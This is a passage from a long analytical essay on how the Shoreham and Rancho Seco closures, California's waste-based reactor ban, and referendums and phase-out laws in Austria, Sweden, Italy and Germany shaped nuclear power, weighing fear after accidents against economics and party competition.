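On 20 April 1989 the NRC gave Shoreham a full-power licence without Suffolk County's cooperation. Refusing to plan an evacuation had therefore delayed federal approval but not prevented it. The New York *Daily News* compared the licensing to a farewell party for the Titanic after it had hit the iceberg, according to *Fission Stories #74* (Lochbaum, 2012). Richard Kessel, who later ran the state authority, told the Long Island Press that Shoreham would have operated if the state had not made its deal. He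 had an interest in crediting the deal, but the licence supports his claim.

New York won because the delay had brought LILCO close to bankruptcy and the state controlled the rates that could rescue it. At Seabrook, in New Hampshire, Governor John Sununu supported the plant, but Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts, part of which lay within ten miles of it, refused to take part in emergency planning. Massachusetts could delay Seabrook, whose main owner went bankrupt in 1988, but Dukakis had no comparable control over that company's rates. The NRC licensed the plant in March 1990, and it started up that year.

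### Who paid for Shoreham

LILCO put Shoreham's final cost at $5.6 billion, including about $2 billion in borrowing costs. Stockholders absorbed $1.4 billion, went without dividends for five years and received a tax deduction for part of the loss. Customers had to pay the other $4.2 billion over 40 years, plus about $965 million for closing, dismantling and owning the plant. In 1994 Shoreham accounted for $424 of the average household's electricity bill, or 32 percent. LILCO charged 18 cents per kilowatt-hour at the time, the highest rate in the country and nearly twice the national average.

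Most of that money had been spent before the closure. Customers would have had to pay for building Shoreham even if it had opened, so the $4.2 billion overstates what the veto cost them. Because of the closure, they lost the electricity the plant would have produced and paid the $965 million, minus whatever they would eventually have paid to dismantle an old reactor. The $965 million also overstates the loss to the island as a whole, because $418 million of it was for taxes and similar payments.

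### California's waste condition

California's ban came three years before Three Mile Island. Proposition 15, an initiative on the June 1976 ballot, could have restricted existing reactors as well as new ones. Days before the vote, the legislature passed a milder set of laws, and voters then rejected the proposition by about two to one. One of the new laws barred the state's Energy Commission from approving any new reactor until it found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. In 1978 the commission reported that no such method existed. San Diego's electricity company gave up Sundesert, a planned two-reactor plant, after the legislature declined to exempt the plant from the law.

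Two utilities challenged the ban, and the Supreme Court ruled in April 1983 in *Pacific Gas and Electric*. The court held that Congress had reserved nuclear safety for the federal government, so a state could not ban reactors because it thought them unsafe. But states had kept their traditional authority to regulate power stations on grounds of need and cost. California argued that without permanent disposal, spent fuel would pile up and might force reactors to shut or impose unpredictable costs. The court accepted this as an economic reason and let the ban stand.

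California may well have given an economic reason for a decision based on fear. The court declined to investigate the legislators' motives, partly because a state that wanted no reactors could reject them one at a time anyway, as too expensive or unnecessary. Two justices, Blackmun and Stevens, would have gone further and let a state refuse reactors on safety grounds. They thought Congress had taken control of how to build reactors safely but had left states free to decide whether to have them.

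California wrote its ban as a moratorium, but only the federal government could meet the condition for lifting it. The government promised to start taking spent fuel by 1998 but has never opened a permanent repository. So a requirement that legislators could defend as prudent in 1976 became an indefinite ban without any later legislature having to vote for one. On Long Island, a rule meant to make evacuations work similarly gave a county a way to keep a reactor from opening. In both cases, the law made approval depend on a government that had no duty to act.

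Many other states passed restrictions before and after the accident. Connecticut, Wisconsin, Kentucky, Illinois and West Virginia also tied new reactors to progress on waste. Montana and Massachusetts required a statewide vote, and Oregon required both a vote and a waste repository. Minnesota banned new plants in 1994. Utilities were ordering almost no reactors by the time most of these laws passed, so the laws had few projects to stop.

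At least five states have since eased or lifted their restrictions on new reactors. Wisconsin lifted its restriction in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. Illinois allowed small reactors in a 2023 law and large ones in a law signed in January 2026. California's legislature voted in 2022 to keep its last nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, running until 2030, but kept the ban on new reactors. None of the five states has yet completed a new reactor. Repealing a ban is easy for a legislature, but a utility still has to find the money to build. The federal evacuation rule was also still in force, in amended form, in July 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 50.47 Emergency plans*.

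### Rancho Seco and the economic objection

Voters could also close a working reactor if they owned it. Rancho Seco, near Sacramento, belonged to a public utility with an elected board. Its reactor came from the same manufacturer as those at Three Mile Island. It ran poorly, producing only about 40 percent of its potential output over its life, and after a serious malfunction in December 1985 it stayed shut for more than two years. In June 1988, two years after Chernobyl, voters narrowly chose to give it another trial. It kept having problems, and on 6 June 1989 about 53 percent voted to close it. The utility shut it down the next day.

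This sequence suggests that Rancho Seco's performance mattered more than Chernobyl. Fear may well have influenced some votes in a close result, but the same voters had kept the plant open when the accident was more recent. A reliable reactor with low running costs would probably have stayed open.

The claim that Shoreham was uneconomic anyway is only partly right. Nobody would have started the plant knowing it would cost $5.6 billion, and LILCO and the State Energy Office said in the early 1990s that Long Island would need no new capacity until at least 2005. But by 1989 the plant was finished, and a finished reactor can be worth running even if it was a mistake to build. LILCO's other power stations burned mostly oil, so Shoreham would have saved fuel even if its capacity wasn't needed. LILCO wanted to run the plant until the state made giving it up more attractive.

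The objection is strongest for the reactors that California never approved. Many projects planned elsewhere were cancelled without any state ban, and Sundesert might have been too. The ban therefore probably prevented few reactors in its first decade, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cannot account for any of that effect. The ban would matter more if demand recovered, because a California utility would have to persuade the legislature to change the law before it could build.

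## Austria, Sweden and Italy: decisions by referendum

Rancho Seco's owners voted to close it, but in Austria, Sweden and Italy, and later in Switzerland and Taiwan, the whole electorate voted on nuclear power. Austrians voted in 1978, Swedes in 1980, and Italians in 1987 and again in 2011. Each of these votes went against nuclear power in some form, but only Austria's decision still stands. The Swedish state is buying a stake in a company that plans new reactors, and Italy's parliament passed a law in 2026 to prepare for new reactors there.

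### Austria: a finished plant that never ran

Austria's parliament unanimously ordered the country's first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, about 35 kilometres west of Vienna. Builders began work on the reactor of about 732 megawatts in April 1972 and finished it four years later. But according to *before the referendum*, a history on the plant's website, opposition grew from 1975 and drew in people from every party. The Social Democratic government of Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, the trade unions and industry supported the plant. In 1976 the government began a campaign to inform citizens about the benefits and safety of nuclear power, but it set off a public argument instead, and large demonstrations followed in 1977.

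Kreisky called a referendum in June 1978. By then the plant was complete and had all its permits, according to *Austria’s 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power* by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE, so the strongest argument for voting Yes was that the money would otherwise be wasted. On 5 November, 1,576,709 Austrians voted to open the plant and 1,606,777 voted against, on a turnout of 64 percent. The No side won by 30,068 votes, or 50.5 percent to 49.5, and Zwentendorf would have opened if one in a hundred No voters had voted Yes.

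The result was so close that almost anything could have decided it, but the usual explanation is Kreisky's suggestion that he would resign if he lost. This gave his opponents a reason to vote No whatever they thought of reactors. The conservative People's Party had long favoured nuclear power but came out against the law on the ballot. In *Austria*, a chapter in a comparative study of nuclear politics, Müller attributes several such changes of position to parties giving up a policy to win votes or office. He calls the rejection a "party competition accident" in the chapter's subtitle.

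PLAGE disputes that the resignation threat had this effect in *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein*, partly on the basis of a survey from the summer of 1980 that asked 1,500 Austrians how they would vote if the referendum were held again. That is a sensible test, because Kreisky had stayed in office and a second No would no longer have removed him. He won the 1979 election and resigned only in 1983, when his party lost its majority. However, the Three Mile Island accident happened between the referendum and the survey, and it could have moved some voters from Yes to No while others moved from No to Yes.

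The Austrian vote came almost five months before Three Mile Island, so no reactor accident can explain it, although many people certainly feared the plant.

On 15 December 1978 parliament unanimously banned the use of nuclear fission to generate electricity. The ban was an ordinary law, and supporters of the plant spent the next seven years trying to repeal it. *Wendepunkte und Kontinuitäten* (1998), a civic-education volume from Forum Politische Bildung, describes the referendum as the end of Austria's nuclear debate. *The rejection of nuclear energy in Austria*, a paper in *Momentum Quarterly*, puts the end after Chernobyl, and the repeal attempts support that date. The paper also attributes the eventual consensus more to the political parties and big interest groups than to the protest movement.

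Zwentendorf's owners had probably decided its fate before Chernobyl. They had kept the plant ready in the hope of a reversal, but in March 1985, thirteen months before the accident, they agreed on what *after the referendum*, another page on the plant's website, calls its "secret liquidation", and began selling the fuel and other parts. The whole venture, including the years of maintenance, had cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. The accident made it politically hopeless to propose another plant. In 1997 parliament voted unanimously to keep Austria free of nuclear power, and in 1999 it put the ban in the constitution, where only a two-thirds majority can remove it.

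The anti-nuclear position has since become part of Austrian foreign policy. Austria pressed the Czech Republic to close its Temelín plant, near the border, and in 2022 it went to court to stop the European Union from classing nuclear power as a green investment. The Local's *Why is Austria so anti nuclear power?* (2021) reports that Sebastian Kurz, a conservative chancellor, tried without success to persuade the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia to give up nuclear power. It also reports that state kindergartens in Vienna routinely ask parents to consent to iodine tablets in case of a nuclear accident abroad.

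### Sweden: three ways to vote for a phase-out

Three Mile Island led to Sweden's referendum. The Social Democrats, then in opposition, had refused calls for one but changed their minds within days of the accident. Their reversal also kept the question out of the general election due that September. Sweden then had six working reactors and another six finished or under construction.

Sweden's ballot of 23 March 1980 offered three options, all of which provided for eventually giving up nuclear power.

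| Option | Main supporters | What it proposed | Share of ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderates (conservatives) | Use no more than the twelve reactors, then phase them out as the need for electricity, jobs and welfare allowed | 18.9% |
| 2 | Social Democrats, Liberals | The same, with public ownership of large power stations and more energy saving | 39.1% |
| 3 | Centre party, Communists, Christian Democrats | Build no more reactors and close the six working ones within ten years | 38.7% |

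The remaining ballots were blank. Option 2 won narrowly, and its phase-out plan was nearly the same as option 1's. Together the two options won 58 percent of the vote, and under both, the number of working reactors would double before the phase-out. The last two reactors started up in 1985.

Sweden's 1980 referendum was only advisory, so parliament had to interpret the result. It set 2010 as the deadline for closing the last reactor, assuming that a reactor would last about 25 years. The distant date suited the politicians, few of whom would still be in office by then. It also gave industry and households three decades to get used to nuclear power, which soon supplied nearly half of the country's electricity.

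Fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden within days, and in 1988 parliament decided to bring the first closures under the phase-out forward to the mid-1990s. Three years later the Social Democrats, Liberals and Centre party agreed to drop those early dates. In 1997 another deal between parties dropped the 2010 deadline too, in exchange for closing the two reactors at Barsebäck, which stood about 20 kilometres across the water from Copenhagen and had long angered the Danes. The reactors closed in 1999 and 2005, and the state compensated their owner. They are the only Swedish reactors that closed as a direct result of the phase-out policy.

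Four more reactors closed between 2015 and 2020, two at Oskarshamn and two at Ringhals, but this time the owners made the decision. They cited low electricity prices, a special tax on reactors, and the cost of new cooling systems that the regulator required after Fukushima. The tax was a political choice and the cooling systems were a response to an accident, so the financial pressure had several causes, as it did in the United States. Still, the owners kept their six newer and larger reactors running under the same regulator.

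Sweden reversed its phase-out in stages. In June 2010, the year the last reactor was due to close, parliament voted 174 to 172 to let owners replace old reactors with new ones at the same sites, but no owner did. After the 2022 election, a centre-right government that depended on the Sweden Democrats, a pro-nuclear nationalist party, changed the country's target from renewable to fossil-free electricity. It lifted the limits on the number and location of reactors and then offered state money to build them.

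In May 2026 the Swedish government proposed buying 60 percent of Videberg Kraft, a company set up to build reactors next to Ringhals. POWER magazine's *Blykalla, Studsvik File for Up to 1.7 GW of New Swedish Nuclear* put the initial payment at 1.8 billion kronor, about $194 million, with up to 34.3 billion more during construction. The state would also cover part of the fixed costs of handling the new reactors' waste, estimated at 122 billion kronor, a liability that could run until 2159. The government confirmed the purchase in June. Vattenfall (2026), the state-owned utility that is selling the shares, announced that Rolls-Royce SMR would supply three small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. Other companies have applied to build reactors elsewhere.

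None of this has yet produced a reactor. The European Commission still has to approve the state aid, which the government expects it to do late in 2027, and the first unit could be ready in the mid-2030s, according to Demokraatti's *Ruotsi päätti tukea uutta ydinenergiahanketta* (2026). The Finnish paper also cites calculations of around €40 billion for the three reactors, but the final price is unknown.

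The September 2026 election could have disrupted the plan. The Social Democrats, who have criticised its cost, came first but failed to form a government. The Centre party then changed sides, and in late November it joined three centre-right parties in an agreement that "the planned expansion of new nuclear power will continue", according to Cunnane's *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (2026). In 1980 the same party had led the campaign to close every working reactor within ten years. The new government has only 136 of the 349 seats in parliament, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Kristersson wird erneut Regierungschef in Schweden* (2026), so it needs to be tolerated by the Sweden Democrats, who agree with it on nuclear power.

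The Centre party's shift was an extreme example of a common pattern. The *Conclusion* of the comparative study to which Müller contributed finds that big parties across Western Europe competed with each other over nuclear power and were remarkably willing to change position. It rejects the familiar picture of anti-nuclear protesters and Greens on one side and the established parties on the other.

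### Italy: closure after a vote that did not require it

Italians voted in November 1987, eighteen months after Chernobyl. Italian referendums of this kind can only repeal existing laws, so voters were asked three technical questions rather than whether they wanted nuclear power. The first was whether to end a national committee's power to choose a site for a plant when the region concerned had failed to do so. The second was whether to end payments to towns that accepted nuclear or coal plants, and the third was whether to stop Enel, the state electricity company, from taking part in nuclear projects abroad. All three repeals passed. On the site question, turnout was 65.1 percent and about 80.6 percent voted for repeal, according to La Voce di Venezia's *Nucleare, Senato approva legge delega*.

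These repeals would have made new plants harder to build, because a region that did not want one could decline to name a site and a town had less to gain from accepting one. They did not require any existing plant to close, but the government read the result as a rejection of nuclear power in general and decided on a phase-out in 1988. Italy's last two working reactors, at Caorso and Trino, closed permanently in 1990. Work also stopped on two larger reactors at Montalto di Castro, which were well advanced, and Enel turned the site into a fossil-fuel power station.

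Chernobyl cannot account for most of the nuclear capacity that Italy planned but never built. A 1975 energy plan called for more than 46 gigawatts by 1990, but later plans cut that figure, and by 1986 only the two reactors at Montalto were under construction. The reactors still working that year had a combined capacity of less than 1.3 gigawatts. The accident therefore accounts for the lost operating years of a few mostly small reactors, the two at Montalto, and any that Italy might have ordered later.

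Silvio Berlusconi, who won the 2008 election, made the first attempt to bring nuclear power back to Italy. His industry minister, Claudio Scajola, wanted up to ten reactors and a quarter of the country's electricity from nuclear power by 2030. Parliament passed the necessary law in July 2009. Enel, by then partly private, set up a joint company with the French utility EDF to study building at least four large French reactors. Ten regions challenged the law in the Constitutional Court and lost in June 2010. However, the government had to rewrite its siting rules, and it did not name the members of the new safety agency until November 2010.

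Opponents had already gathered signatures for a referendum before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The Italian government then declared a one-year moratorium and repealed parts of its own law, hoping to make the vote unnecessary. Berlusconi said publicly that he wanted to give people time to calm down. Italy's highest court of appeal let the vote go ahead on the amended law, and in June about 94 percent of voters chose to repeal it.

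Such a referendum is valid only if more than half of the electorate votes, and about 55 percent did. Fukushima made a large majority against nuclear power likely, but the other questions on the ballot probably helped turnout pass that threshold. Voters were also deciding on the privatisation of water services and on a law that, according to Grandi (2026) in *Nucleare*, let Berlusconi evade the judges.

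Even without Fukushima, Italy might have no working reactor today. The government had hoped to start construction by 2013. Grandi, who campaigns against nuclear power, points out that the Finnish reactor of the same French design took 16 years to build, about three times as long as planned. An Italian reactor begun in 2013 and built at that pace would have started up in 2029.

### Italy's second attempt to return

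Giorgia Meloni's government presented its own nuclear bill in 2025. The lower house approved it on 4 June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate followed on 23 September by 81 to 51. The law came into force on 15 October. According to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026), it does not authorise any reactors or choose any sites, but gives the government twelve months to write rules for authorising reactors and choosing sites, as well as for safety and waste. The energy minister has mentioned 2033 or 2034 for the first plants, but this forecast is not legally binding.

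The government gives energy security as one of its main reasons. Italy imports a great deal of energy, including electricity from French reactors, and wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have made that dependence look risky. Public opinion has also shifted, but only modestly. Reuters' *Italian Parliament backs Meloni’s plan to restart nuclear power* cites a June poll in which 51 percent supported a restart but a majority opposed a plant near their homes. Another June poll found about 55 percent in favour of new types of plant, and support was strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl.

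Money may be a bigger obstacle than public opinion. Zampano (2026), in *Italy’s parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy*, reports industry estimates of €3 billion to €6 billion for one small 300-megawatt reactor, before grid connections. That is €10,000 to €20,000 per kilowatt, and Sweden's would cost even more if the €40 billion figure is right. Michele Governatori of the climate think tank ECCO expects the new rules mainly to show that few private investors are interested. Italy also has no permanent storage site for the waste from its old reactors, because none of the places judged suitable is willing to host one.

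Whether parliament may overturn two referendums is disputed. Grandi wants a third vote. He cites a 2012 Constitutional Court ruling that struck down an attempt to bring back rules on local public services that voters had repealed in 2011. He reads the ruling as letting parliament re-enact a repealed law only if the political situation has changed and the new law deals with something different. He accepts that fusion would count as different, but the new plants would use fission like the old ones.

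The government replies that advances in technology and safety have made the 1987 vote obsolete. The 2012 ruling leaves some room for this argument because the judges also allowed for a change in factual circumstances, and fifteen years and a European energy crisis may well qualify. The parliament in the 2012 case had waited only two months.

### Why the Austrian vote lasted

Hydropower does not fully explain why Austria has kept rejecting nuclear power, though it supplies more than half of the country's electricity. Sweden also gets a large share of its electricity from rivers, and it still runs six reactors. Italy has much less hydropower relative to its needs and has gone without reactors since 1990. To replace Zwentendorf, the Austrians built a coal and gas station rather than a hydropower plant. It stands nearby, at Dürnrohr, and used the power lines intended for the reactor.

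An explanation based on how much nuclear electricity each country had to give up fits the three cases better. Austria had none, so its politicians could honour the referendum without causing power shortages, and most of the cost was money already spent. Italy's few working reactors supplied only a small part of its electricity, so it could close them and import more. By 1985 Sweden had twelve large reactors, and closing them meant replacing nearly half its electricity. Swedish governments repeatedly promised to close them and repeatedly put it off, even after Chernobyl had contaminated parts of the country. A plant that has never run is the easiest to give up, but Italy gave up working plants without much more difficulty because it had so few.

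Imports support restraint less reliably. Plentiful French electricity made it easy for Italy to close its reactors in 1988, but nearly forty years later Meloni's government cited the country's dependence on foreign energy as a reason to build reactors.

The legal ban seems to have mattered less at first than it does now. Austria's 1978 ban was an ordinary law, like the Swedish restrictions that parliament lifted by two votes in 2010, and it might also have been repealed if Chernobyl had not happened. By the time the ban entered the constitution in 1999, no major party wanted a reactor, so the constitutional ban followed from an existing consensus. It could still outlast that consensus, because if Austrian opinion shifted as far as Italian opinion has, a government with an ordinary majority could not repeal it.

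Italy never banned nuclear power. Its voters repealed particular laws, and in 2009 and again in 2026 a new majority in parliament replaced them. The 2009 attempt failed because the Fukushima accident happened before construction began, much as Chernobyl had ended Austrian attempts to repeal that country's ban. The 2026 attempt has so far produced only a law. High costs, reluctant regions and the memory of two accidents have been enough to keep Italy without an operating reactor for 36 years.

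## Germany: from local protest to the last shutdown in 2023

Germany gave up far more nuclear power than Austria or Italy did. Its reactors supplied a peak of 30.7 percent of the country's electricity in 1999 and 22.4 percent in 2010 (Winter 2013, *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany*). Days after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government ordered operators to stop the oldest reactors, although there had been no accident at a German plant. The last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023. Winter, a law professor who supports the exit, thought the causes of the Japanese accident, a tsunami and a coastal site, hardly applied to Germany.

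The government could act so quickly because German politicians had been arguing for 25 years about how to close the reactors and had already passed one law to do it.

### Wyhl and the protest movement

Germany's main parties all supported nuclear power when parliament passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1959, and companies built 32 commercial reactors under it between 1962 and 1989. Local groups began to oppose new plants in the early 1970s. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, on the upper Rhine, for nine months. Winter thinks the alliance there between left-wing academics and conservative farmers mattered a great deal, because together they could put pressure on more than one party.

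The protesters also went to court, where they usually lost. The 1959 act required whatever precautions the current state of science and technology made necessary, and judges read this strictly. If scientists called for more protection than engineers could provide, the plant could not get a licence. But in 1978 the Constitutional Court ruled that nobody could demand absolute safety and that citizens had to accept some "residual risk". Four years later another federal court refused to consider whether the country needed a new plant's electricity. At Wyhl, a local court held that the reactor's pressure vessel needed a concrete shell in case it burst, but higher courts overruled that decision. The state government still refused to issue the remaining permits because the protests continued, and the reactor was never built.

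German states issue nuclear licences under federal supervision, so a state government that changed its mind could stop a plant that the courts had approved. This also happened at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, where North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against plutonium technology and refused to license the operation of a finished fast breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium as it runs. As at Shoreham, the owner had spent the money before discovering that it lacked the consent it needed.

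Winning in court could achieve little. Judges annulled permits for the Mülheim-Kärlich plant over procedural errors and earthquake risk, but by then it had already been running. The owner threatened to claim compensation from the state for issuing unlawful permits. It eventually gave up both the plant and the claim in return for permission to produce the lost electricity at its other reactors, which would therefore run longer.

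The movement did better at building its own expertise. Sympathetic scientists and lawyers published in specialist journals, testified at licensing hearings and set up institutes such as the Öko-Institut in Freiburg. When a government later wanted to close reactors, it could draw on two decades of the movement's technical and legal work.

Construction began on Germany's last three reactors, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, in 1982, four years before Chernobyl. The accident therefore cannot explain why new construction ended, just as Three Mile Island cannot explain the collapse of American orders. Protest was one cause, but it is hard to say how much it contributed. Winter lists protest, economics and political change as reasons Germany abandoned two related projects, the fast breeder and a plant to reprocess used fuel, but does not rank them.

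### Chernobyl, the Greens and the first phase-out

The Green party, which grew largely out of the anti-nuclear movement, won its first seats in the federal parliament in 1983. In 1984 it proposed closing every nuclear installation immediately. The party entered parliament three years before the Chernobyl accident, although Schneider (2025) says in *Germany’s Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games* that public concern after Chernobyl helped it do so.

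Chernobyl's main political effect was on the Social Democrats, who had supported nuclear power in government. After the accident they resolved at a party conference to end its use, and by February 1987 they had introduced a bill to do so. The governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats voted it down, but the Social Democrats, one of Germany's two largest parties, still wanted to close the reactors from then on.

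While in opposition at the federal level, the Social Democrats could slow the nuclear industry through the states they governed, but they could not close it. State officials demanded very extensive documents before approving any change to a plant, a practice their opponents called "exit-oriented law enforcement". The federal environment minister ordered the states to speed up, and in 1990 the Constitutional Court confirmed that he could give such orders.

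A national phase-out required a change of federal government, which came in 1998, twelve years after Chernobyl. The Social Democrats and Greens formed a coalition and promised a "comprehensive and irreversible" exit. After long negotiations, the government reached an agreement in 2000 with the four companies that owned the reactors, and parliament made it law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and gave each existing one a fixed allowance of electricity it could still produce, set to give it a total operating life of about 32 years. Owners could transfer an old reactor's allowance to a newer one, which gave them a reason to close the oldest plants early.

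The law limited each reactor's total output but set no closing dates, so a reactor could last longer by producing less. The newest German reactors started up in 1988 and 1989. If they had run steadily, the last would have used up its allowance in about 2021.

The exit stayed in place while Christian and Social Democrats governed together from 2005 to 2009. Then the Christian Democrats won enough seats to govern with the Free Democrats, who also wanted the reactors to run for longer. In 2010 the new coalition gave reactors built before 1980 an average of eight more years and newer ones 14. In return, the owners would pay a new tax on nuclear fuel. But the coalition kept the ban on new reactors and described nuclear power as a bridge to renewable energy. The extension became law on 8 December 2010, three months before Fukushima.

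### The spring of 2011

Chancellor Angela Merkel argued that if an advanced country like Japan could not prevent the Fukushima accident, Germany had to reconsider nuclear power fundamentally. Within days her government announced a three-month moratorium, during which inspectors would check all 17 reactors. The seven oldest had to shut down, and an eighth, already out of service, had to stay off.

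The legal basis for the shutdown order was weak. Under German law, authorities that wanted improvements to a licensed reactor often had to pay for them unless they could show a significant danger. The government instead used a clause that let it stop a plant without compensation in a situation that might endanger life, health or property. The owners argued that an accident in Japan had not made any German plant more dangerous. A court in Hesse later found the order unlawful for the Biblis plant, but by then parliament had closed the reactors by statute.

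On 27 March voters in Baden-Württemberg, a rich southern state with several reactors, ended 58 years of Christian Democratic government. The Greens and Social Democrats took over, and the Greens gained their first state premier, in the state where the protest at Wyhl had begun 36 years earlier. The vote was not only about reactors, since a local fight over Stuttgart's new railway station, Stuttgart 21, had also hurt the Christian Democrats.

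Merkel had meanwhile appointed an Ethics Commission to advise on the exit. It concluded that Germany could replace its reactors with renewable energy and greater efficiency and still meet its climate targets at an affordable cost. Winter agreed with the recommendation and called it a bold step given how uncertain such forecasts are. According to Schneider, the commission also thought that the quarrel over nuclear power was harmful, and that a "poisonous social climate" should be part of any ethical judgement of the technology.

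A law passed in the summer of 2011 closed the eight idle reactors for good and withdrew the extra output granted the previous year. It also set closing dates for the other nine, with the last due to shut at the end of 2022. Nearly every party in parliament backed the phase-out. French politicians kept their country's much larger fleet running after the same accident.

### Fear, votes or an old decision

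The best evidence of fear comes from a German survey that reaches almost 11,000 households and 20,000 people a year, according to a presentation by Krekel (2015). In *How natural disasters can affect environmental concerns, risk aversion, and even politics*, Goebel, Krekel and colleagues (2015) compared answers from before and after the Fukushima accident, and did the same for Switzerland and Britain. Germans became significantly more worried about the environment, and more of them described themselves as very risk averse, probably because they thought one of their own reactors could melt down too. In an earlier version of the research, *Natural Disaster, Policy Action, and Mental Well-Being*, Goebel, Krekel and colleagues (2013) put the rise in environmental concern at 20 percent and found that the government's change of policy offset the increase in mental distress.

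Goebel and colleagues found that support for the Green party rose across Germany, but in Switzerland and Britain it rose only among people who lived close to reactors. We would expect this if fear mattered more where a party was ready to use it. The survey is limited evidence about the phase-out decision, though, because worry about the environment covers much more than reactors, and a change in voters' feelings does not show why a government acted. The Swiss government also chose a phase-out in 2011, although the accident had moved Swiss voters less.

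Schneider argues that the decision was mainly a product of party competition. Voters who cared about nuclear power tended to trust the Greens on it, and seven states held elections in 2011. By closing the reactors, Merkel took away her rivals' strongest issue. In her memoirs she mentions the coming elections and a 45-kilometre human chain from Stuttgart to the Neckarwestheim plant, which protesters had organised before the accident. Tratzmiller's interviews with senior experts also suggest that removing nuclear power from the political agenda was an important goal.

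Later events fit this account. The Greens lost ground in the polls, and in 2013 the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies had their best federal result since 1990. Markus Söder, who as Bavaria's environment minister was among the loudest supporters of an immediate halt, now favours nuclear power. Schneider infers that he and others had never really changed their minds about the risk in 2011, but this goes further than the evidence. The euro crisis had drawn press attention away from energy well before the 2013 election, and a politician could have been sincerely alarmed about nuclear power in 2011 and about gas supplies in 2022.

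Some researchers who disagree with Schneider put more weight on beliefs or public debate. Haunss and Hollway, for example, studied who made which demands in the press and concluded that the exit resulted largely from an intense argument, which party politics could not explain. Schneider objects that their method shows when politicians changed position but not why. The same objection applies to his own claim about motives, since he has no direct access to the politicians' thoughts either.

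His own survey is more useful for explaining why the exit met so little resistance. Between August 2011 and October 2012, he and his colleagues questioned organisations active in climate and energy policy, and 48 gave usable answers. Of these, 36 belonged to a coalition in favour of the energy transition. By the organisations' own estimates, those 36 held more than three-quarters of the total influence. The sceptics were mostly businesses with few links to one another. Because the survey began after parliament had voted, it cannot show how many of the 36 had changed position since March. The Free Democrats took no part, and few ministries answered.

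But it also shows that organisations with opposing views exchanged information. Once Schneider accounted for ordinary working relationships, agreement on the issues made almost no difference to who talked to whom. Environmental groups and research institutes were near the centre of this network. The movement had taken decades to get from the building site at Wyhl to that position, and it cannot have got there in the five months after Fukushima.

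Fear and party competition are less separate than this debate suggests. Closing reactors could win or save votes only because many voters were afraid of them, so if a government closes reactors after an accident to keep frightened voters' support, the closures are still an effect of fear. Organising explains why the same news had a greater political effect in Germany than in Britain, which also had reactors but had no comparable Green party in parliament.

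Fukushima's effect should also be measured against the plans that existed before it. Compared with the 2002 law, the 2011 law barely changed the end date, from about 2021 to 2022. Compared with the 2010 extension, it took about eight years of operation from each of seven older reactors and 14 from each of ten newer ones, a total of 196 years. Germany had already decided to give up nuclear power before the accident, which led it to reverse a three-month-old decision to delay the exit.

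Even the 196 years are probably an upper limit, because the extension might not have lasted. The Social Democrats and Greens both opposed it, and Merkel needed the Social Democrats to form a government after the 2013 election, so they could have demanded its repeal. Winter stresses how long the movement had worked for an exit, but he thinks parliament would probably not have decided on one without Chernobyl and Fukushima. He is right about Chernobyl if the accident turned the Social Democrats against nuclear power, because the Greens could not have passed the 2002 law alone.

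### What the owners received

Three of the four owners, RWE, E.ON and Vattenfall, sued for compensation in the Constitutional Court. Vattenfall, as a Swedish company, also took Germany to an international arbitration tribunal under a treaty that protects foreign investment in energy. Winter, writing while both cases were open, expected the tribunal to be more generous than the court. German courts let parliament abolish old property rights without payment when it reorganises a whole field of law, has a strong public reason and gives owners time to adjust.

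The Constitutional Court upheld the exit in 2016, but it required compensation for some of the output that RWE and Vattenfall had been promised in 2002 and could no longer use. It also required compensation for money that owners had spent on their plants during the few months when the extension was in force, but not for the extra years of operation. In 2021 the government settled with all four companies for about €2.4 billion, and Vattenfall dropped its arbitration case. The companies had already recovered more than €6 billion in nuclear fuel tax after the court struck down the tax for unrelated reasons.

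Compensation of €2.4 billion was low for a fleet that had supplied more than a fifth of Germany's electricity. The owners had agreed to fixed amounts of output under the 2002 law, thereby accepting that their reactors would close, so they could later claim only for what the 2011 law took from those amounts. Winter also points out that the large utilities could expect to earn money from renewable energy, which the state was subsidising, so politicians did not have to fear that closing reactors would ruin the companies.

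### What replaced the reactors

The best-known estimate of the harm comes from *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, which Jarvis (2022) wrote with Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha. As Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase*, they trained a machine-learning model on power plant data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They then ran the model with and without the reactor closures, and the difference is the estimated effect of the phase-out.

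Without the reactors, Germany burned more coal and relied more on imports. Illness from the extra coal smoke accounts for most of the cost. In an early version of the paper, from 2019, the economists estimated about 1,100 additional deaths from air pollution and a total cost of about $12 billion each year. More than 70 percent of that total came from the deaths, so each was valued at around $7.6 million. The published version lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. People often quote the figure of 1,100 deaths alone, but it belongs with the older, higher cost estimate.

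Winter, by contrast, cites research finding that renewable energy replaced most of the lost nuclear output and greater efficiency made up for the rest. He also notes that Germany exported more electricity than it imported in 2011. Both accounts can be true. Renewable electricity grew enough to fill much of the gap, but Germany was already subsidising it before Fukushima. If the reactors had kept running, the new wind and solar power would have replaced coal instead. Germany could also remain a net exporter while importing more than it otherwise would have.

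The estimate's main weakness as a measure of what Fukushima caused is that it assumes the reactors would otherwise have kept running. Under the 2002 law, many of the oldest reactors would have closed during the 2010s anyway, so the whole cost is due to the accident only if the 2010 extension would otherwise have survived. The exit may also have made it easier to pass renewable energy laws, since Winter describes the 2011 package as a bargain that combined the two. Deschenes says the results hold even after allowing for faster investment in renewables, but nobody can be sure how much of that investment the bargain produced.

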